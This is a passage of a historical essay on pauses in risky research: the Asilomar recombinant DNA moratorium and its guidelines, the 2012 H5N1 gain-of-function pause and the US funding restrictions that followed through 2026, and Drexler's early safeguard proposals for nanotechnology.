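| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes; DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened host organisms |
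| High | Giving new drug resistance to the more virulent human pathogens | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested host organisms |

Scientists were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products. But many Type 2 experiments could now go ahead with weakened organisms in a moderate-risk laboratory. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that the level assigned to an experiment was provisional and could rise or fall with later evidence.

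They also expected weakened organisms to make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude", and thought some would be available soon. Advocates of delay in other fields do not always have such a clear engineering task to complete.

On the last morning Brenner asked for a vote on whether "the pause is over" and work should proceed with safeguards, and the meeting agreed overwhelmingly. Berg then put the whole provisional statement to a show of hands as the lunch bell rang. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

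### The guidelines and how they loosened

A new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine, each type of experiment received two ratings. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required air locks and protective clothing. Biological containment ran from EK1, which used the standard laboratory *E. coli* strain K-12, to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required feeding tests in animals.

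These rules were not law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, one in Israel and one in Italy. The NIH withdrew some of his funding, and for three years he found it harder to win new grants.

Three kinds of evidence led officials to relax the rules. British researchers who had studied K-12 in the human gut reported at Asilomar that it was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977 specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain stretches called introns, which animal cells remove before making a protein. Bacteria can't remove introns, so a stray animal gene would be unlikely to produce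 a working protein in a bacterium.

Berg drafted a follow-up to his 1974 letter in February 1978. He wrote that researchers had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and seen no sign of harm to people or the environment. That record was encouraging but not conclusive, since many of the studies had used the precautions in question. The findings about K-12 and introns were stronger evidence because they concerned the organisms themselves.

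The NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Accounts of the next step differ. Distillations reports that the guidelines became non-mandatory in 1981. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that some of the Asilomar organisers wanted a voluntary code, but the NIH kept the committee and loosened the rules further. By about 1982 local institutions handled what little oversight remained.

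Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines set the research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the initial strictness did less damage than the lack of a clear procedure for revising the rules promptly. Without one, a proposal to relax the rules could look like an attempt to break them. By the beginning of 1979 even Singer, who had helped start the process, was worried that the NIH was moving too slowly. The moratorium ended more easily than the guidelines did, probably in part because only the moratorium had a review date.

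### What moved them

Fear for laboratory workers was well founded. Many of the scientists now splicing genes were biochemists, and *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes Zinder's remark that most of them did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection. Some still pipetted cultures by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. Around 1973 Berg had the members of his laboratory tested for antibodies to SV40, and all of them had the antibodies. Nobody was ill, but the virus had plainly been getting out of the test tubes.

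Nobody knew what would stop recombinant DNA from causing danger, and Baltimore later said that this "ignorance led to fear". Mertz, who had followed the debate about genetic engineering as a student, feared both an accident and a step towards altering people. The official discussions addressed accidents but not the altering of people.

Legal liability did not come up until the third evening at Asilomar, when a panel of lawyers described what could happen after an accident. A technician might sue the head of the laboratory, as Time reported, and the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over the rules. Berg recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". This helps explain why the scientists agreed on a text the next morning, but not why they had stopped work seven months earlier.

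Some scientists also wanted to keep rule-making among themselves. *Trust in Science*, an article about gene editing, quotes Berg's later statement that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". At the conference, Lederberg said he worried that the recommendations would become legislation. According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun.

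The order of events helps separate these motives. When Berg gave up his experiment in 1971, nobody outside the field was threatening to regulate it. By February 1975 outside control was a real prospect, and the desire to avoid it clearly influenced the form of the rules. The same scientists could have both motives, because anyone who feared an accident also had good reason to fear the public's reaction to one.

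### Restraint under competition

#### The patent

While the moratorium was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method of gene cloning. In May 1974, a newspaper article about bacteria that might one day make insulin had caught the attention of Niels Reimers, who managed the university's inventions. Cohen submitted the paperwork in June, a month before the publication of the Berg letter, which he had signed. Stanford filed in November, just before the legal deadline.

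Stanford's patent application didn't break the moratorium, because nobody had agreed to stop filing patents, but it looked bad, and people at Stanford knew it. In February 1975 Reimers wrote to a university administrator about how other scientists would see Stanford's motives if it sought a patent while advising them to "go slow". Berg feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Robert Helling, who had worked on the first cloning experiment and considered himself a co-inventor, asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

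Cohen defended the patent by saying that the university had taken the initiative and that he would not profit personally. He later told critics that Stanford would require companies using the method to follow the NIH guidelines. The patent might therefore have worked as a safety rule, since it could reach companies that took no federal money. Reimers was more modest, having told the NIH in 1974 that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists. Yi finds little evidence that the patent regulated anything in the race that followed.

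#### The race for insulin

After Asilomar, several groups competed to clone the insulin gene, including Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich of that laboratory began cloning rat insulin DNA with a plasmid called pBR322, which he thought the NIH had cleared. The NIH had approved the plasmid but not yet certified it, and its rules required certification before use. The group learned of the mistake on 4 February, but work with the clones continued until early March and showed that one of them contained insulin sequences. The researchers eventually destroyed the clones.

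The group then published the result in *Science*, describing work with a different, certified plasmid. The NIH had certified that plasmid only three weeks before the experiment was finished, and some people suspected the group had not done the work as described. An observer who spent months in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

The physical danger was probably small, since the plasmid had already passed one stage of review, but the breach is still serious evidence about the effects of competition. The researchers may have started with the wrong plasmid by mistake, but they chose to continue for a month after discovering the error. This happened in a leading laboratory less than two years after Asilomar, and UCSF investigated only after a rumour had spread. The moratorium had meant a few people waiting for months, whereas the guidelines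 meant many more people following detailed procedures for years while a valuable result was within reach.

#### A way around the rules

Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976. Working with natural human insulin DNA required a P4 laboratory, and very few existed. Walter Gilbert's rival group from Harvard eventually used one in Britain. In February 1977 Boyer instead arranged for chemists at the City of Hope hospital in southern California to build an insulin gene from scratch. The strictest rules existed because natural animal DNA might contain hidden viruses, but a gene made by chemists would contain only what they put in. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, later said the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". In September 1978 Genentech's bacteria made human insulin.

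Genentech was trying to avoid the burden of the rules, but it also avoided much of the supposed hazard. The rules had slowed the riskier method, which made the safer one attractive, and the fastest competitor chose it. This is a small example of differential technological development, although nobody at Asilomar had planned it.

The rules also did not apply to Genentech, a private company, because they depended on federal grants. Critics warned at the time that the guidelines would not bind commercial research, but Genentech and the drug maker Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee around 1980. By then most of the rules were mild, and Fredrickson believed that the committee's review helped to prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. The companies' cooperation shows that they would accept oversight when it was useful and placed little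 burden on them, but not what they would have done if the committee had told them to stop.

#### The city of Cambridge

Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory brought the dispute to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, suggested that scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. After a crowded public hearing, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the experiments and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, listened to more than 100 hours of testimony, and recommended letting the work proceed. The city then passed a local law that largely followed the NIH guidelines.

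A stop in one city could put Harvard's scientists behind their rivals, but it couldn't slow the field, because laboratories in California carried on. Other towns considered restrictions too, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, none of which became law. Berg, who had asked for the original delay, travelled the country arguing against such measures.

European governments also worried about falling behind. Cassata and de Chadarevian write that the European Molecular Biology Organization, an association of leading scientists, worked to align European rules with American ones so that neither side would have an advantage. It also backed a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg, which was soon obsolete because the rules had relaxed.

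### Later judgments

Watson became the moratorium's harshest critic, though he had once been cautious himself. At an earlier conference on laboratory hazards in January 1973, a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for controlling cancer. Watson objected that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work. He signed the Berg letter the next year, then called himself a "jackass" for doing so. In 1977 he described the moratorium as "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". He subtitled an article, *Recombinant DNA Research* (Watson, 1977), "Imaginary Monster" and followed it with *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly* (Watson, 1978).

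His argument was better than his insults. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) summarises the warning he and Lederberg gave at the conference that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring the police into the laboratory. The hearings and bills of the next three years partly confirmed their warning. But difficulty in measuring a risk doesn't justify treating it as zero. Going ahead without rules would also have meant guessing, and the Asilomar scientists at least said that their guess was provisional.

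The feared hazards proved small, but Fredrickson argues that this should not count against people who could not have known it. Still, some reassuring evidence, including the gut studies, was available at Asilomar, and he concedes that the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on it properly. The rules also restricted some of the experiments that could have shown how large the risks were. The case for stopping in 1974 therefore seems stronger to me than the case for keeping strict rules until the end of 1978.

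Another complaint is that Berg invited the wrong experts. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad" because so few had handled dangerous germs. He had voted for the statement, but later said he had not had time to consider all the issues. The historian Sheldon Krimsky thought the organisers should have sought people from public health, environmental groups and workers' safety organisations, though he admitted that a wider meeting might have lost control of the issues. The Cambridge review board's experience suggests that this danger was manageable, since ordinary residents heard both sides and reached much the same rules as the scientists. But they took months, and the Asilomar meeting had less than four days.

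The narrow agenda is harder to defend, although a conference that tried to cover every issue would probably have reached no agreement. Governments were also dealing with biological weapons, one of the subjects the conference left out. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the international treaty against them came into force only a month after Asilomar. But the Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly went on making such weapons.

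No comparable forum existed for the commercial questions. Several people at Asilomar knew about Stanford's patent application, but most did not. The participants wrote safety rules for a field of university scientists just as it was becoming an industry. One of them later complained that the conference had done little or nothing about the effect of business on universities. The omission also affected safety, because competition to produce insulin strained the rules within two years.

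Those who call Asilomar a success can point out that the moratorium held, work resumed under rules that most researchers followed, and the rules loosened when the evidence changed. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) takes the history of the guidelines as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. That claim needs qualifying, because although scientists wrote the guidelines, a government agency funded the research and could punish people who broke the rules.

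Restraint set some of the pioneers back more than others. Genentech's shares doubled in value on their first day of sale in October 1980, the same day Berg learned that he had won a Nobel Prize. Mertz, who had destroyed her hybrids eight years earlier, got no share in the patent. Fifty years after Asilomar, Baltimore said that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did". Berg was less sure in 1977, when he told a television interviewer that what they did had been right in that time and place, but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

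## Pauses on gain-of-function research in virology

In 1974, molecular biologists asked colleagues to postpone experiments that few had begun. Partly following their example, influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause a type of experiment that two groups had already completed, and the voluntary pause lasted a year. The US government later stopped funding similar work from 2014 to 2017 and again from 2025, whether or not the researchers agreed. The voluntary and government pauses had different strengths and show different things about the researchers who stopped.

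### Bird flu that spread between ferrets

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people. By late 2011, more than half of the few known patients had died, and most had probably caught the virus directly from birds, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The virus did not pass from person to person, but health officials feared that it might evolve to do so.

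Two groups studied whether that was possible, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo. Each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as substitutes for people. The US government paid for both studies, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

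People soon called this "gain-of-function" research. Strictly, the term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such changes have nothing to do with pandemics. Epstein writes that the ambiguity complicated policy and public debate for the next decade.

Fouchier and Kawaoka thought their results would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic, or that someone would use the published details to cause one deliberately. Fouchier did little to calm them. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he told an influenza conference that a "stupid" experiment had worked, and called the product "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

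Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research open to misuse, recommended that the journals leave out certain details, but it had no power to make them do so. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes the recommendation as unprecedented, because scientists had never had to withhold results from an approved, publicly funded project after submitting them. In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

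### Sixty days that became a year

On 20 January 2012, while the publication dispute continued, 39 researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Fouchier and Kawaoka both signed. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the two men had promoted the idea with the advisory board's chair, Paul Keim. NIH, which had funded both studies, said it would observe the pause too.

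Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, welcomed the pause but thought it "overambitious" to expect an international plan in 60 days. The 60 days did prove too short. In February, a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended continuing the pause until the authorities had clarified the safety conditions the work required, and the researchers agreed.

By October, the three scientists who had started the pause wanted it to end. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued that some countries had settled their conditions for the research and that waiting for every country was unreasonable. On 23 January 2013, forty scientists declared the pause over. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) lists the Netherlands and China among the countries the researchers considered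 ready. Canada would allow the work only at the highest level of containment. Japan and the United States had not finished their reviews.

Fouchier said the American review might take another one to three years. "So, how long do you want us to wait?" he asked in WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*. He planned to resume within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund, but Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules.

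#### Safety or persuasion

The signers were fairly open about wanting time to persuade people. In their announcement, they stressed the need to "clearly explain the benefits of this important research", described the possibility of an escape as a "perceived fear", and assured the public that the experiments had been safe. Fouchier said of the pause, "It's a pity that it has come to this," and admitted that he and his colleagues were worried that a government might stop the work.

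When the pause ended, the researchers described its purpose in much the same way. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues listed its aims in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (2013), starting with explaining the public health benefits, then describing the safety measures and giving governments time to review their policies. Richard Webby, another signer, said the biggest lesson was that researchers should discuss the importance of such work earlier. "That's our job, to highlight the benefits," he said.

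This was not dishonest, since scientists who think that a risk is small and that the public misunderstands it have good reason to stop and explain themselves. But their argument differs from the one Berg made in 1974, when he and his colleagues said they did not know how dangerous their experiments were. The influenza researchers had largely made up their minds. Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* quotes Kawaoka as saying, when the pause ended, "The greater risk is not doing research."

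The pause still had some safety benefit, since for a year researchers who observed it could not accidentally release a virus from these experiments. Dutch advisers re-examined the conditions in Fouchier's laboratory and approved them, the WHO issued safety guidance, and NIH drafted criteria for funding such work. But most of this work consisted of governments deciding what to permit. Nobody produced anything comparable to the weakened bacteria that biologists began designing at Asilomar, which would have been difficult because the dangerous property was the one researchers wanted to study.

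The pause also did not stop publication. Both papers appeared while it was in force, so anyone who feared that the details would help a terrorist had more reason to worry by the end of the year. Osterholm supported the research and trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to do it carefully. But "all we have to do is be wrong once," he said, and he worried about laboratories with lower standards that could now read how the work was done.

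Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to resume "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. He also complained that people who did or funded the work had dominated the meetings about it. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that an independent analysis was still missing, though it credited the pause with bringing more scrutiny of the claimed benefits. The influenza researchers gave up a year of follow-up experiments but kept and published their results, whereas Janet Mertz had destroyed her hybrids.

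### Criteria for American money

In February 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, issued a framework for deciding whether to fund experiments likely to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. A proposal had to meet seven criteria, including that its question be very important to public health and that there be no safer way to answer it. Officials above the funding agency also had to approve the proposal, since the agency might be biased toward its own projects.

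Epstein thinks the most important criterion was that the altered virus could arise through natural evolution, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a virus that would almost never evolve naturally has little value, because people are very unlikely to encounter it. But the virus could still escape, and the research would then be the only likely source of the disease it was supposed to help prevent.

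Virologists remained interested in this kind of work after the year of discussion. H7N9, another bird flu, killed people in China in early 2013, and 22 virologists then announced that they wanted to develop strains that could spread through the air between mammals (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014, *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*). The department extended its framework to H7N9 that August.

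### The split of 2014

In 2014, leading American government laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated. Someone found vials of smallpox that should have been removed or destroyed decades earlier. A culture of relatively harmless bird flu turned out to contain the deadly H5N1 strain. None of these accidents involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous, but they happened in laboratories that the public expected to be the most careful in the country.

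Two groups of scientists drew opposite conclusions. The Cambridge Working Group, whose founders included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been credibly quantified and the work had been compared with safer experiments. Scientists for Science, which included both Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential". Its members added that the risks and benefits are hard to assess accurately in advance because discoveries are often unexpected.

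Most of the Cambridge group's demand concerned a narrow part of virology. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, which makes the critics' case, defines novel potential pandemic pathogens by four features: they probably spread efficiently among people, they cause serious disease, the population has no immunity to them, and they differ genetically from anything in circulation. A scientist could accept strict limits on such pathogens and continue with nearly all other research on infectious disease. But this narrow part was Fouchier and Kawaoka's own programme, so they had much more to lose from stopping the experiments than critics who did not do them.

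#### A pandemic every 33 billion years

The two sides also disagreed enormously about the chance of an accident. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an analysis of the ethics, sets out the rival estimates. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in biosecurity, used records of infections in laboratories at the second-highest level of containment. They estimated that each year of this work in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Multiplying the lowest figures gives an average of 200 deaths for each laboratory-year, and multiplying the highest gives 1.4 million. (The published range begins at 2,000 because it uses only the higher probability.)

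Fouchier started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and concluded that an accident would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate was one pandemic per 10,000 laboratory-years, so their estimates differ from his by a factor of at least three million.

Nearly all of that gap depends on how much the extra precautions help. Good equipment, vaccination and training can each reduce the risk, and their combined effect can be very large if they fail independently. But some mistakes defeat several precautions at once. The contaminated culture of 2014 is an example, because a person who believes they are handling a mild virus has no reason to take the precautions meant for a deadly one. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists three outbreaks of SARS, a severe respiratory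 disease, that came from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. None became a pandemic, and this record is not enough to calculate a precise probability for Fouchier's laboratory, but it does not justify the confidence in human procedure needed to accept a figure as low as one in 33 billion years.

### The funding pause

On 17 October 2014, the accidents prompted the US government to stop funding research that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (MERS is a severe respiratory disease caused by a relative of the SARS virus.) The pause applied to every federal agency, so researchers could not avoid it by taking a proposal to a different one. The head of an agency could exempt a project only if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

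Unlike the influenza researchers, officials did not set the length of their pause in days. They said it would last until the government had consulted widely and adopted a new policy, and the people it stopped had no control over when that would happen.

The consultation produced the independent analysis that had been missing in 2013. NIH's advisers held hearings, the National Academies held two symposia, and the contractor Gryphon Scientific delivered a long study of risks and benefits in April 2016. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's work suggested that the annual chance of an accident in American research of this type causing a global pandemic was between 0.002% and 0.1%, or between once in 50,000 years and once in 1,000 years.

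The same article then doubled the risk to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the world's research. This gave a chance of between 0.016% and 0.8% a year, or between less than 1% and about a third over fifty years. Gryphon's study was much better than an argument about the age of the universe, but its range is so wide that reasonable people can disagree about whether the work should go ahead.

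In December 2017 the health department adopted a new framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" in general. NIH lifted the pause and began sending risky proposals through an extra layer of review, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. The pause had lasted a little over three years.

#### What money could and could not stop

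The government could enforce its pause because it funded so much of the research. Scientists who disagreed with the pause, as Fouchier and Kawaoka publicly did, lost that funding anyway. The voluntary pause could not be enforced against dissenters and depended on the cooperation of the scientists who valued the experiments most, but it could cover work that American officials had no means of stopping. Until his colleagues agreed to resume, Fouchier held back even the experiments that NIH did not fund.

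The difference between the voluntary and government-imposed pauses is not clear-cut, because fear of a government ban helped produce the voluntary one. NIH's promise to observe it gave the signers another reason to comply. When it ended, the first researchers to restart had permission and funding from sources other than NIH. It is unclear from either pause how long researchers would have waited if nobody had been threatening them.

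None of these rules covered privately funded research in the United States. Epstein writes that covering it would require new regulations under existing law or new legislation. Other countries could also fund the research. According to the article on laboratory infections, 14 laboratories were working, as of 2017, on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. The American pause was in force for almost all of that year. Some of the laboratories may have had projects on hold, but the number suggests that a halt in American funding did not end the research.

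### From review to prohibition

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the dispute. Some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, and US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan drew particular attention, although those viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. In May 2024 the White House announced rules that sent more experiments to special review, as Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported. The rules were narrower than those officials had proposed the year before.

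Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted that the public would not receive detailed information about the riskiest projects. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that other supporters called it the world's clearest set of rules for this kind of science, but asked Congress to extend it to all research, regardless of who funds it. Epstein's main complaint is that officials left out the No Blue Sky principle, which ruled out building a pandemic virus that nature was unlikely to produce. They did require the benefits to justify the risks.

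On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, as the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* explains. They took more than 14 months to produce the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It differs from the earlier rules mainly in banning funding for some work outright.

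| Measure | Research covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 framework | H5N1, and later H7N9, made to spread through the air among mammals | Review above the funding agency, with seven required criteria |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses made more harmful or transmissible | No federal money without an urgent exemption |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Extra review before funding |
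| 2024 policy | A wider set of pathogens, and other research open to misuse | Special review; for pandemic pathogens, benefits must justify risks |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if the work has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | No federal money; a single national board reviews borderline proposals |

The seven outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal grants and become ineligible for new life-sciences funding for up to five years. Any institution that takes federal life-sciences money must also look for such research among its privately funded projects and report it each year. The government learns about some private work this way but gains no power to forbid it. Officials acknowledge in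 a footnote that stopping all such private research would require a new law.

The policy also bars federal money for life-sciences research in "countries of concern". This keeps American money out of laboratories that the government does not trust, but it also gives up influence over them, because officials can no longer set safety conditions through grants.

Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were too broad. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that prevents and treats illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,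 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

The suspensions so far give some grounds for concern. Agencies stopped about 40 projects in 2025, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the new rules. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is a strange focus for a policy against engineered pandemics, and research on it is very different from the ferret experiments that began the argument.

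Virologists who resisted narrow limits in 2014 therefore ended up with much broader ones. An editorial in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* says that scientists never resolved the controversy of 2012, and that COVID-19 revived it. A pandemic with a disputed origin might have led to a ban regardless of what virologists did. But if they had agreed early to give up a few specific experiments, they would at least have had a narrower rule to offer when politicians wanted one.

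By late 2026 the government was enforcing the 2025 suspensions more than the new review system. Funding agencies were due to publish their instructions by mid-November, and universities had until January 2027 to set up review committees. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy as upcoming and advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. Until NIH sets its own requirements, the projects it has already identified as potentially dangerous must stay paused. Some of their researchers have waited longer than the influenza researchers did in 2012, and they have no date for restarting.

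## Early nanotechnology and the attempt to put safeguards first

The molecular biologists and virologists put off experiments they knew how to do. The engineer Eric Drexler and his colleagues in nanotechnology had no such experiments to put off, so they tried to work out safety rules decades in advance. They took the danger seriously but mostly wanted research to go faster.

### A machine that could copy itself

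Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) proposed building with molecules the way a factory builds with parts. A tiny machine called an *assembler* would position a reactive molecule so that it bonded where the designer wanted. By repeating this step, assemblers could in principle make almost anything the laws of nature allow. Drexler later named the process molecular manufacturing. He thought it was possible partly because cells already do something similar. Their ribosomes are molecular machines that build proteins by following stored instructions.

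Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a later book that Drexler co-wrote, compares the idea to an automated factory a million times smaller and faster than usual. The factory is faster because its smaller parts travel shorter distances and can repeat their motions more often.

A single assembler would take far too long to build anything large, so Drexler wanted some assemblers, which he called *replicators*, to build copies of themselves. If one replicator took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours. With that many assemblers and cheap raw materials, people could have inexpensive houses, computers and spacecraft, as well as machines that repaired their cells.

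The copying also made the machines dangerous. A replicator that could feed on common materials without supervision might keep copying itself after it escaped. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem.

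### Why Drexler rejected a general halt

Drexler considered several ways to stop nanotechnology and thought they would all fail. Individual researchers could refuse to work on it, but others would continue. A country or an alliance could ban it, but a more repressive state might then take the lead. He thought such a ban would be worse than unilateral nuclear disarmament, because an aggressor with replicators could occupy or exterminate a whole nation, however bravely its people resisted.

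A worldwide ban seemed more promising to him, but he saw two obstacles. First, ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical, military or commercial value, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw a line. Second, inspectors can look for the rare isotopes that nuclear weapons need, but replicators would be microscopic, and no inspector could be sure that a hidden laboratory wasn't about to make one. Enforcing a ban by war would mean conquering nuclear-armed states and then watching the whole world forever.

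He concluded that somebody would build assemblers eventually, and that it had better be the democracies. He wanted them to have a lead comfortable enough that they could afford to be careful. They would use it to do four things:

- Release *limited assemblers*, which would make only approved products and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all.
- Give researchers *sealed laboratories* the size of a thumb, which would let information out but burn their contents if anyone broke in.
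- Destroy the records of how they had made the first assemblers, so that anyone else would have to start from the beginning.
- Build *active shields*, which would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt down bacteria.

The first three would only buy time for the fourth. Drexler did see a use for "selective, intelligently targeted delay", which would hold back particular threats until defences were ready. This is close to the differential technological development that Bostrom proposed in 2002.

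Drexler admitted that the plan had a weak point, which was that dangerous replicators would become possible before the shields. A replicator would be much simpler to design than a shield that could stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, and the shields would also need assemblers to build them. He hoped that automated engineering could shorten the dangerous period in between. If machines could design a million times faster than people, a one-year lead would allow as much engineering as people could do in a million years. He also expected the leader to use its military advantage to keep rivals from catching up, so that the shields would face only small, secret attacks.

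This plan assumes a lot, because the leader would have to be well ahead in artificial intelligence as well as nanotechnology, and the rest of the world would have to tolerate a greater concentration of power than any in history. Drexler hoped that open institutions with checks and balances would reassure people. But he also warned that the Soviet Union might attack if it feared a secret breakthrough, and a promise of good institutions would probably not have removed that fear.

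His argument also depends on the technology being nearly unstoppable. *Small, but Determined* (Mody, 2004), a study of how nanotechnology's advocates talk about the future, suggests that claims of inevitability can be partly self-fulfilling. Advocates use them to recruit people and institutions, whose involvement makes the technology harder to stop.

### Speaking early

Drexler began thinking about these consequences in the late 1970s and published a technical paper in 1981. He reportedly put off writing a fuller account because the dangers troubled him, until he saw that several fields were heading towards the same technology and nobody was examining it critically.

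When Drexler did write the book, he described the dangers along with the benefits. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) recalled fearing that people would be so taken with the prospect of curing cancer that they would ignore the risks. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave the risks out. He also spoke early because he expected nanotechnology to seize public attention eventually, and he wanted "a sound set of ideas" to be in circulation by then. He kept secret only the details of how to make the first assemblers.

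No leading member of Drexler's circle seems to have asked for the field as a whole to slow down. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that people could do little to slow technology but could improve their foresight more quickly. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked closely with him, called for "a vigorous program of research and development", partly to pre-empt secret work by undemocratic governments. In a letter addressed to the US President, Drexler asked for molecular machines to become a central priority of federal research and complained that fashionable short-term projects were taking the resources.

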